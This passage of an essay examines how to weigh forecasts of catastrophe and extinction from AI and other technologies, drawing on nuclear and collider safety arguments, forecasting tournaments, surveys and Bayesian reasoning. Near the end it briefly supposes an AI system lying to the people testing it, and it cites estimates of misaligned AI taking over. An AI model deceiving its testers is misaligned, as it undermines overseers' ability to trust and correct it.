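Alexander admits that his own side also makes the mistake of arguing from a single example. The AI researcher Stuart Russell often points out that Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy less than a day before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. But one mistaken denial is no evidence that superintelligence is possible, just as a false alarm about coffee is no evidence that AI is safe.

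A failed prediction is better evidence against a new one when both rest on the same kind of reasoning. Von Foerster's 1960 population curve reaches infinity on a fixed date because growth keeps speeding up growth. Some models of an intelligence explosion have the same feature, which is why Thorstad mentions the 1960 paper. The curve fitted centuries of data and then went wrong within about 40 years. Its failure is a reason to distrust forecasts of runaway self-improvement, though it has no bearing on the danger from an engineered virus.

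Cautious people often have to repeat a warning several times before it comes true. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives the example of a doctor whose patient wants to try 100 milligrams of an experimental drug. The doctor advises against it, the patient takes it anyway and is fine, and the doctor then warns him not to go higher. If the patient keeps raising the dose, the doctor may look foolish each time until a dose harms him. But the patient's survival disproves only a prediction that the dose will kill him, not a warning that it might be dangerous. Many supposed failures in the AI debate are warnings that something might be dangerous.

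Predictions of extinction also have a survivorship problem, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. The failed predictions are still some evidence. If ten independent alarms had each had a 50 percent chance of being right, humanity would have had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving them all. At 1 percent each, the chance would have been about 90 percent. The record is therefore strong evidence against people who were nearly certain of extinction, and almost no evidence against people who thought it unlikely but worth guarding against.

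### Reassurances

In *Don't Worry*, Anders Sandberg describes a 1940 *Scientific American* article headlined "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen". Physicists had shown that a splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that can split others, and some people feared that the uranium samples at Columbia University might blow up New York. The samples were harmless, but five years later the United States used a uranium chain reaction to destroy Hiroshima.

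On 26 February 2020, the head of the World Health Organization declined to call the coronavirus a pandemic, noting that there were fewer than 3,000 cases outside China. *On AI Doom* points out that he did not mention how fast the number was growing. Two months later, more than 200,000 people had died and about half the world was under orders to stay at home.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* compares people who raise the alarm about AI with the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Unlike most reassurances, NASA's included a testable number. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of *Challenger*, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Two of the programme's 135 flights ended in disaster. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two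 or more shuttles would have been about one in a million.

Alexander's objection also applies to these cases, because people remember them as failures. A fairer test would include reassurances that turned out to be right. American bomb scientists made two famous calculations within a decade of each other, one right and one wrong.

### The atmosphere and the lithium

Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, as saying it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk igniting the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to cause more fusion, the reaction could spread around the world.

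The project's physicists checked this by comparing how fast hot air gains energy from fusion with how fast it loses energy, mostly as radiation that escapes because air is transparent. A reaction can spread only if the gains are faster than the losses. The physicists didn't know how readily nitrogen fuses, so they deliberately assumed that it fuses very easily. Three of the project's scientists set out the calculation in a 1946 report and concluded that the losses are greater than the gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest at extreme temperatures, where the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains. No bomb then under consideration could have made a large enough volume of air that hot.

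The three scientists still wanted more work on the question, because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Edward Teller, one of the physicists involved, had written in 1945 that the first test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, since the physicists had extrapolated further from known facts. The flash at the first test lasted so long that James Conant, another leader of the project, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and about 20 times as much deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, as the water contains.

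The second calculation was for the hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, code-named Castle Bravo. The designers' best guess was 6 megatons, in a range that Nuclear Weapon Archive gives as 4 to 8, but the bomb yielded 15. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the share of lithium-6 in the fuel's lithium as 40 percent. The designers had assumed that the rest, lithium-7, was inert, but fast neutrons broke it into helium and tritium, and the tritium fed the fusion reaction.

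Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* records that the fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. One of the fishermen died. The public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

The designers' range allowed for uncertainty about the quantities in their model, but the model left out a reaction. The scientists who studied the atmosphere had an easier task, since they needed only an upper limit and could overestimate every danger they knew of. But that doesn't protect against a reaction nobody has thought of. The missed lithium reaction raised the yield to 2.5 times the prediction, and an error that large would have wiped out a margin of 1.6.

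### Allowing for a flawed argument

*Probing the Improbable*, by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, gives a formula for this problem. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the probability if it is flawed.

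Suppose again that a report puts the risk at one in a billion and has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, but that the risk if it is flawed is one in ten thousand rather than 1 percent. The chance that the report is sound, multiplied by its estimate, is almost exactly one in a billion. The chance that it is flawed, multiplied by the risk in that case, is one in ten million. The total is about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure. The correction hardly matters when the reported risk is large. If the report had said 10 percent, the same doubts would have changed the figure by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

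An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundredth of its real age. His theory was wrong because nobody yet knew about radioactivity. The Castle Bravo nuclear test was a failure of the model, because the designers left out part of the physics of lithium that they could have known. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through an error in calculation, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

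Nobody has measured how often safety arguments fail, so Ord and his colleagues look at error rates in other fields. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get the dose wrong in 1 or 2 percent of cases. Physicists who write safety reports have more time and probably make fewer mistakes, but it would be surprising if they made thousands of times fewer.

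The hardest number to estimate is P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Finding a mistake in the calculations for a bridge doesn't weaken the bridge, and a flawed safety argument can still have a true conclusion. If the risk given a flaw is only one in a billion, the possibility of a flaw adds almost nothing to the estimated risk. Anyone using the formula to raise an alarm therefore has to explain why the danger would be considerable if the argument failed. Ord and his colleagues make a similar point with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world, but there is no known way that it could, and *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so.

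A second argument helps if it doesn't depend on the first. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, independently of the other, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million.

### Particle colliders

Two particle colliders have provided the main test of this reasoning. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), on Long Island, started up in 2000, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, in 2008. Some people feared that collisions might create a black hole or trigger the decay of empty space. Others feared that they might produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more of the same.

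Cosmic rays cause similar collisions on the Moon without destroying it, but this doesn't fully establish that colliders are safe. Anything a cosmic ray produced would be moving fast and might fly harmlessly through a planet, whereas a collider could produce something slow. One of the studies behind RHIC's safety report therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other in space. Any strangelets they made would slow down, end up inside newly forming stars and make them explode. Astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often, so the study put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

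Ord and his colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent. Even if an error left a risk of only one in a million, the possibility of error would add about 3 in a billion to the total risk, which is more than the reported limit. They also note that RHIC had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety case left out observation selection effects. If Thomas is right, the safety case needed no correction on this point, so the omission is a doubtful example of a flaw.

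The LHC's physicists did better by giving several arguments about black holes, each of which would hold even if the previous one failed. First, several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. Second, if they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have made charged ones that stopped inside the Earth long ago, and the Earth has survived. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter before the Earth's natural end or fast enough to have destroyed dense old stars that astronomers can still see.

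The published analysis concluded that there was no significant risk and gave no probability. But *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the analysis, spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 1 in 10^40. That can only be the chance of disaster if the analysis's arguments are sound. If there were a one in a million chance that they all failed, and a one in a million chance of disaster in that case, the total would be 1 in 10^12, which is tiny but 10^28 times Mangano's figure.

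Ord and his colleagues also calculated how low the risk would have to be. Destroying the Earth in 2008 would have killed at least 6.5 billion people. If society were willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the research, the chance that the safety argument was flawed and a disaster followed would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the chance of a flaw was 1 in 10,000, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had justified so low a figure and that the safety report should not be the last word. Many physicists would find 0.15 percent absurdly high, since a mistake in the paper would not itself be a reason to expect a disaster. The LHC has since run for years without harm, but this was very likely even if the risk of disaster had been 1 in 10,000, so it doesn't settle the matter.

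The physicist Adrian Kent criticised the strangelet assessments in 2000. Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, recalls that his colleagues resisted even the elementary point that people should weigh a risk by its impact as well as its probability. A limit of 2 in 100,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth allows for about 100,000 expected deaths among people now alive, or 10 trillion by Kent's very rough figure if future generations are included. These are upper limits, and the real risk may have been zero. Kent objected that physicists had called the experiment safe based on a limit that wasn't low enough to show it. He also found mistakes in how different versions of the assessments stated their probabilities. He believes the physicists' old arguments would meet much stronger resistance today.

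Most of Kent's 2026 paper is about a more speculative possibility, that physicists will find laws beyond quantum theory that make computers, and therefore AI, much more powerful. He would rather humans found them before machines do. He thinks there is about a 1 percent chance that new kinds of measurement will have this effect in the medium term, and that even a chance a thousand times smaller could justify research. But he says people would first have to compare this with other unlikely dangers of similar size, to avoid Pascal's mugging, in which tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes determine every decision.

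### The same discount for arguments that predict disaster

The formula applies equally to arguments that a catastrophe is likely, as Ord and his colleagues say. It is a weighted average, so it moves any estimate towards what a person would believe if the argument failed. Doubt about an argument should therefore lower an extremely high estimate, just as it raises an extremely low one.

Suppose an argument implies a 95 percent chance that superintelligence would kill everyone, and someone who rejected the argument would estimate the chance at 1 percent. If there is a 0.1 percent chance that the argument is flawed, the overall estimate stays close to 95 percent. If there is a 50 percent chance of a flaw, the estimate falls to 48 percent, and if there is a 90 percent chance, it falls to about 10 percent.

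An argument about superintelligence is far more likely than 1 in 1,000 to be flawed. The collider physicists were applying well-tested theories, and others could check their equations. Yudkowsky and Soares are reasoning in ordinary language about a machine that nobody has built. Pinker is doing the same when he says that engineers will test such a machine before they rely on it. Suppose his argument puts the risk at one in a million and is also as likely to be flawed as sound. If we again assume a 1 percent risk in case the argument is flawed, the estimate rises 5,000-fold, to about 0.5 percent. The same adjustment lowers the alarming estimate by 47 percentage points.

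Correcting for possible flaws in the arguments changes alarming and reassuring estimates symmetrically only if both arguments are equally likely to be flawed and both estimates are equally far from a fallback of 50 percent, the probability a person would use if the argument failed. Estimates of 95 and 5 percent, each with an even chance of a flaw in the argument, would then become 72.5 and 27.5 percent. With a lower fallback, the alarming estimate falls by more than the reassuring one rises. Few people would choose 50 percent as their fallback, and the reference classes that might supply a better figure give widely different ones. To be consistent, people must still treat equally careful arguments alike, whichever conclusion they support.

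The discount applies to the result of a single argument. Ord's 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is his overall credence, which should already allow for the possibility that the arguments are wrong, so discounting it again for that reason would count the same doubt twice.

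## What forecasts of extinction are worth

Ord's estimates are one person's credences. Researchers have also collected credences from large groups, to see whether informed people agree and whether people with good forecasting records reach different answers. The most elaborate such exercise was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. Some of its 169 participants were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters famous, helped organise it.

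### The tournament of 2022

Participants first made forecasts alone. Experts then discussed theirs with other experts, and superforecasters with other superforecasters, before the organisers mixed the teams and showed each team another team's arguments. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers mostly paid for persuasive arguments, accurate forecasts of smaller events that might lead to a disaster, and accurate guesses about what other participants would forecast. They paid for guesses on the reasoning that someone who can't know what careful people will say does best by working out the true answer and assuming that they will too.

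"Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion below it give most of these median estimates.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
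| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The two groups argued for months, with money at stake, and hardly anyone changed their mind. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the institute asked a few of the forecasters again, and most kept their estimates. Some participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most, thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions and noticed no one with much expertise in machine learning. Another participant spent 90 minutes on one forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. But more time doesn't seem to be enough, since 22 people in a later study had 50 to 100 hours each and barely converged either.

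The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42 percent of them, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, many of whom consider existential risk a priority. Roughly half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. The experts' 6 percent estimate therefore comes from people willing to spend months on extinction, and a typical virologist or computer scientist might have given a different figure.

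### How they did on nearer questions

By 2025 the institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. It reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. Individually, though, they failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend.

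Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across that question and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent.

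The experts' greater accuracy about AI doesn't show that they are also more reliable about extinction. They expected faster change in green technology too, which made their forecasts there less accurate. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did. A general expectation of rapid change would have helped with the questions about AI and hurt with those about climate technology, even without special insight into either.

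The institute also found correlations close to zero between individuals' accuracy and their views of the long-term risks. This is weak evidence, because accuracy on 38 questions, many of them about matters like hydrogen prices, is a rough measure of anyone's judgment. But neither side can yet claim that the better forecasters agree with it. More of the questions resolve in 2030.

Forecasts since then have mostly underestimated AI progress again. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI researchers had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem,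 in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd himself had given only a 7 percent chance that AI would solve such a famous problem by the end of 2027.

### From capabilities to extinction

A forecast of extinction from AI combines at least two estimates, and Todd's results bear mainly on one of them. If extinction from AI requires very powerful AI, then

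P(extinction from AI) = P(powerful AI) × P(extinction, given powerful AI)

A forecaster who underestimated AI progress should raise the probability that advanced AI will be built, but the superforecasters' low figure depended mostly on how unlikely they thought such AI was to cause extinction. After the tournament, the institute asked them to assume that AI as capable as humans would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.38 percent to 1 percent, still well below the experts' 3 percent.

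The second factor depends on whether a capable system would have dangerous goals, whether people would notice in time, and whether anything could reach the last survivors. A mathematics benchmark tests none of these. Todd's own comparison shows that abilities and their effects can develop differently, since he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

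Fast progress can still raise the second factor by leaving less time to adapt. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI is to kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their median estimate as 2 percent if progress is slow until 2030, and 10 percent if AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. Recent progress is therefore a reason for more concern, but the same fivefold increase would still raise the superforecasters' 0.38 percent to only about 2 percent.

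Samotsvety, a team that has done very well in forecasting competitions, is more worried, as a reader points out in the discussion of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Thirteen of its members put the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 25 percent. This isn't an estimate of extinction, since people could survive a takeover, but it would be hard to reconcile with 0.38 percent unless the takeover left most people alive.

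### What surveys of experts measure

Surveys reach more people than tournaments but require less work from each participant. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5 percent, and the mean was higher, at 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high answers. The middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

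That question had no deadline and covered outcomes in which everybody lives but humans lose control of their future. A researcher who thought extinction impossible could still have answered 50 percent. Researchers who worry about AI may also have been more willing to reply.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a much lower threshold. It defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to something intangible such as democracy, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. The study consulted 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and then revise. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts rated 24 risks from AI. For 18 of them, they put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10 percent or more, assuming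 that nobody took additional precautions. The highest figure was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

The figures look high even for such a low threshold. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. The risks overlap heavily, so the experts' total must be lower, but they can't consistently put it below 21.5 percent. By comparison, the institute's panel gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, an easier condition with 20 more years to meet it. Saeri and colleagues say their figures summarise what the experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

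### When 241 models agree

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 survey question. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The answers of the researchers surveyed in 2023 had varied five times as much.

Agreement among many judges is impressive only if they reach their answers independently. If the errors in any two models' estimates have a correlation of r, averaging n estimates is worth as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two independent estimates. Nobody knows the real correlation, but the models learned from much the same text, and developers use similar methods to shape their answers. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters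 or other authorities in 18 percent of the explanations. Most of the models can't be repeating the dispute of September 2026, since half of them came out before 5 March that year.

The study is good evidence that people who ask an AI system this question will usually get a figure near 10 percent, which suggests a consensus that human experts don't have. Copying alone makes it harder to explain why the typical estimate rose from 7 percent among the cheapest models to 13.2 percent among the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. Their estimates may be more accurate, or their developers may have trained them differently. Kauk suggests testing whether the answers persist when developers remove published estimates from the training data.

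*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's own panel of four leading AI models. In September 2026, the panel's median forecast for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47 percent by 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. The institute's reason for trusting the models is that an AI model had matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark two months earlier. That supports trusting them on questions like those in the benchmark, but the tournament's follow-up found no sign that forecasters who do well on such questions favour any particular view of extinction.

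These are the main recent figures with the questions behind them.

| Who answered | What would happen | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers in 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No deadline | 5% |
| The experts of Saeri and colleagues | A million deaths, $100 billion lost or similar | 2030 | 21.5% for the highest-rated risk |
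| The institute's expert panel in 2026 | AI kills a tenth of humanity | 2050 | 2% |
| The 241 models of Kauk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No deadline | 10% |

### Percentages and odds

How a question is asked can affect the answer more than who answers it. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed members of the public about extinction. When it asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million, as a reader noted in a comment below the institute's announcement. A drop that large would turn 5 percent into 1 in 20 million.

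Few people can have had a stable belief about the risk, since their answers depended on whether they were asked for a percentage or for odds. Most percentages in daily life lie between 5 and 95, so someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may write 1 percent and consider that low. Odds bring to mind lotteries, where a chance of one in a million is normal. The version with odds also included examples of very unlikely events, which may have pulled the answers down further. To test this, another reader proposed swapping the examples, so that people asked for percentages would see very rare events, such as death by lightning, and people asked for odds would see common ones, such as a coin landing on tails.

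An employee of the institute said that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but thought it would be smaller for the tournament's participants, since many experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but a much smaller effect could still be large. If using odds lowered the AI experts' estimates by a factor of 1,000 instead of a million, their 3 percent would become about 1 in 33,000. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that nobody knows how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events from people, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low. He still thinks publishing them is useful, because people who argue about policy can then say where and why they disagree.

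### Three ways to justify a number

Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer governments to ignore these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction from AI.

Estimating a risk by induction requires a reference class of similar past cases. The choice of class may change a car insurance estimate by about a fifth, but the candidates for AI are cases like animal extinctions and the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor think these provide no evidence about whether anyone can build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

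Deduction starts from a theory. Combined with induction, it works fairly well for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and physicists can use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need by assuming it would match the brain's, but even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control the AI.

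The only remaining basis for a forecast is subjective judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that it still requires induction or deduction and only excuses the forecaster from explaining them. They read the reasons that tournament participants gave and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as that AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally wipe out humanity. A good record in other fields doesn't help much either, since nobody would believe a successful election forecaster who announced without evidence that aliens would land within a year.

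They are right that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that "the median expert said 3 percent" is a weak one. But they also conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, partly because these would probably increase the risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. A government that does nothing is also acting on an implicit estimate of the danger.

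Defenders of forecasting add that the alternative to numbers is usually vague words. Asked what probability they attached to phrases such as "probably", 23 NATO officers gave widely varying answers. "Negligible" is just as unclear. Defenders also argue that forecasts can be useful for events without close precedents. Contributors to the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34 percent in mid-December 2021 and at 70 percent on 11 February 2022, when some commentators were still writing that it would not happen. But wars have happened many times, so this example gives little support to forecasts of extinction.

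Numbers also let people check whether their beliefs are consistent. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. She also gives a 1 percent chance to an AI cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate of extinction to 1 in 1,000. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of the attack multiplied by 1 in 1,000 already gives a risk of 1 in 100,000, ten times her estimate. She may decide that the attack would raise her estimate by less than she said, or that her current estimate is too low. If she had only called the risk "negligible", she might never have noticed the problem.

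Defenders also suggest trusting people who have been right about AI so far. That is sensible for forecasts of AI progress but less helpful for forecasts of extinction, because in the follow-up, accuracy was unrelated to views on the long-term risks.

### Why scores miss exaggerated risks

Another difficulty is that the Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, barely distinguishes between very low forecasts when the event doesn't happen. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1 percent scores 0.01² = 0.0001, and a forecast of 0.01 percent scores 0.0001² = 0.00000001. The forecasts differ by a factor of 100, but their scores differ by less than 0.0001.

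On an ordinary question, such as who will win an election, a forecaster who gives the eventual winner a 60 percent chance scores 0.16, and one who gives 50 percent scores 0.25. That difference of 0.09 is as large as the total difference across 900 questions about rare events that never happen. A forecaster who is slightly better at elections can therefore have the best overall score while exaggerating every tiny risk a hundredfold.

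Another common measure, the logarithmic score, penalizes exaggeration somewhat more. But a forecaster who says 0 percent gets an infinite penalty if the event happens. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages people who are unsure to choose the higher end of their range.

They also imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast, but one never gives a probability below 1 percent. If they answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be fairly sure of identifying the better one with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

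But their conclusion that nobody could detect such an error is too strong. Most of those forecasts are needed only because ordinary questions add noise. If a forecaster gives 1 percent to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, he is probably exaggerating, because the chance of that would be only about 5 percent if his forecasts were right. The institute has begun to study forecasts of unlikely events, and a list of a few hundred such events could show who exaggerates in general.

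Such a list still couldn't show who is right about extinction, which is a single question. Suppose someone in 2022 found the experts' estimate of the risk from AI, 3 percent, and the superforecasters' estimate, 0.38 percent, equally believable. If humanity is alive in 2100, her confidence in the experts' figure should fall from 50 percent to 49.3 percent.

### "More than 10 percent"

These problems drew public attention in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

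Hubinger's estimate changed as others repeated it. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes him correctly but a few lines later describes the estimate as a chance of destruction by 2030. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) uses the same date in its headline. But the estimate covers the decade from September 2026, which ends in 2036. If the risk were the same every year, 10 percent over the decade would mean about 4 percent by the end of 2030. Hubinger's figure for 2030 may well be lower, because *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he considers current risks low. Maxwell also adds a condition, "without proper safeguards", that Hubinger's sentence didn't contain. If 10 percent were the risk without proper safeguards, the overall risk would be lower, whereas the estimate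 as Hubinger worded it should already allow for the chance that safeguards work.

The number indicates how worried Hubinger is. His worry is worth knowing about because he works on the problem at a leading company, though Marcus's point that technical skill doesn't make someone an expert on everything else applies to him too. The number is also clearer than the sentence before it, because even a person who thinks the chance is one in a billion could agree that AI "could" kill everyone, and Hubinger plainly means something far more serious.

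But the number doesn't include his reasons or the chance he gives each step. The institute's expert panel gave a 2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger's estimate is at least five times higher, for a far worse event and in less than half the time. Nobody can tell from the figures alone whether he expects faster progress than the panel does, trusts safeguards less, or thinks a hostile AI could kill everyone more easily.

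Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recounts that Geoffrey Hinton recently called a 10 percent risk of extinction "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Harford notes that people make predictions for many reasons, including small talk, attention and reputation. Even an accurate prediction may not help with a decision. He gives the example of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never seriously considered that people might want it in laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the risk of extinction was exactly 10 percent still wouldn't know whether to spend its money on vaccines, computer security or alignment research.

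Harford prefers the institute's forecasts of smaller disasters, because people can observe those and learn from them. They are also easier to check than the warnings that followed Hubinger's. In November 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* reported that another safety researcher, Nikola Jurkovic, put the risk at 50 percent, five times Hubinger's figure. If that meant extinction, it is at least a bolder forecast. Suppose someone finds 50 percent and 1 percent equally believable as the risk by 2030. If humanity survives until then, her credence in the higher figure should fall to about a third. If she instead compared 10 percent with 1 percent over the decade to 2036, survival would lower her credence in the higher figure only from 50 to about 48 percent.

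## Why the same evidence persuades some people and not others

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters argued for four months in the 2022 tournament, but neither side materially changed the other's views. Two people can agree about what a piece of evidence shows, respond to it correctly and still disagree afterwards because they started with different priors, so the continued disagreement doesn't show that either side wasn't listening.

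### Different priors, same evidence

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1 in 10 means odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a credence, then has a simple form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

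Two people who start with different estimates of a risk can both reason correctly about the same evidence and end up further apart in percentage points. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that technology will end humanity this century, and Ben thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000. Both then learn something that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, which multiplies their odds by ten. Anna's odds rise from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of about 53 percent. Ben's rise from 1:9,999 to 10:9,999, or about 1 in 1,000. Anna now thinks extinction is more likely than not, while Ben still thinks it is very unlikely.

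Ben would need four independent pieces of evidence this strong to reach even odds. By then Anna would be 99.9 percent sure. Enough evidence will lead almost any two people to agree, but evidence that strong is scarce for an event that has never happened.

They may also disagree about the likelihood ratio. Suppose an AI system lies to the people testing it. The lie is strong evidence of danger to someone who thought only a dangerous system would lie, but almost no evidence to someone who expected every capable system to lie at some point, dangerous or not. Bayes' rule doesn't supply the prior, so Ben's 1 in 10,000 needs as much justification as Anna's 1 in 10.

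### Eight weeks of argument

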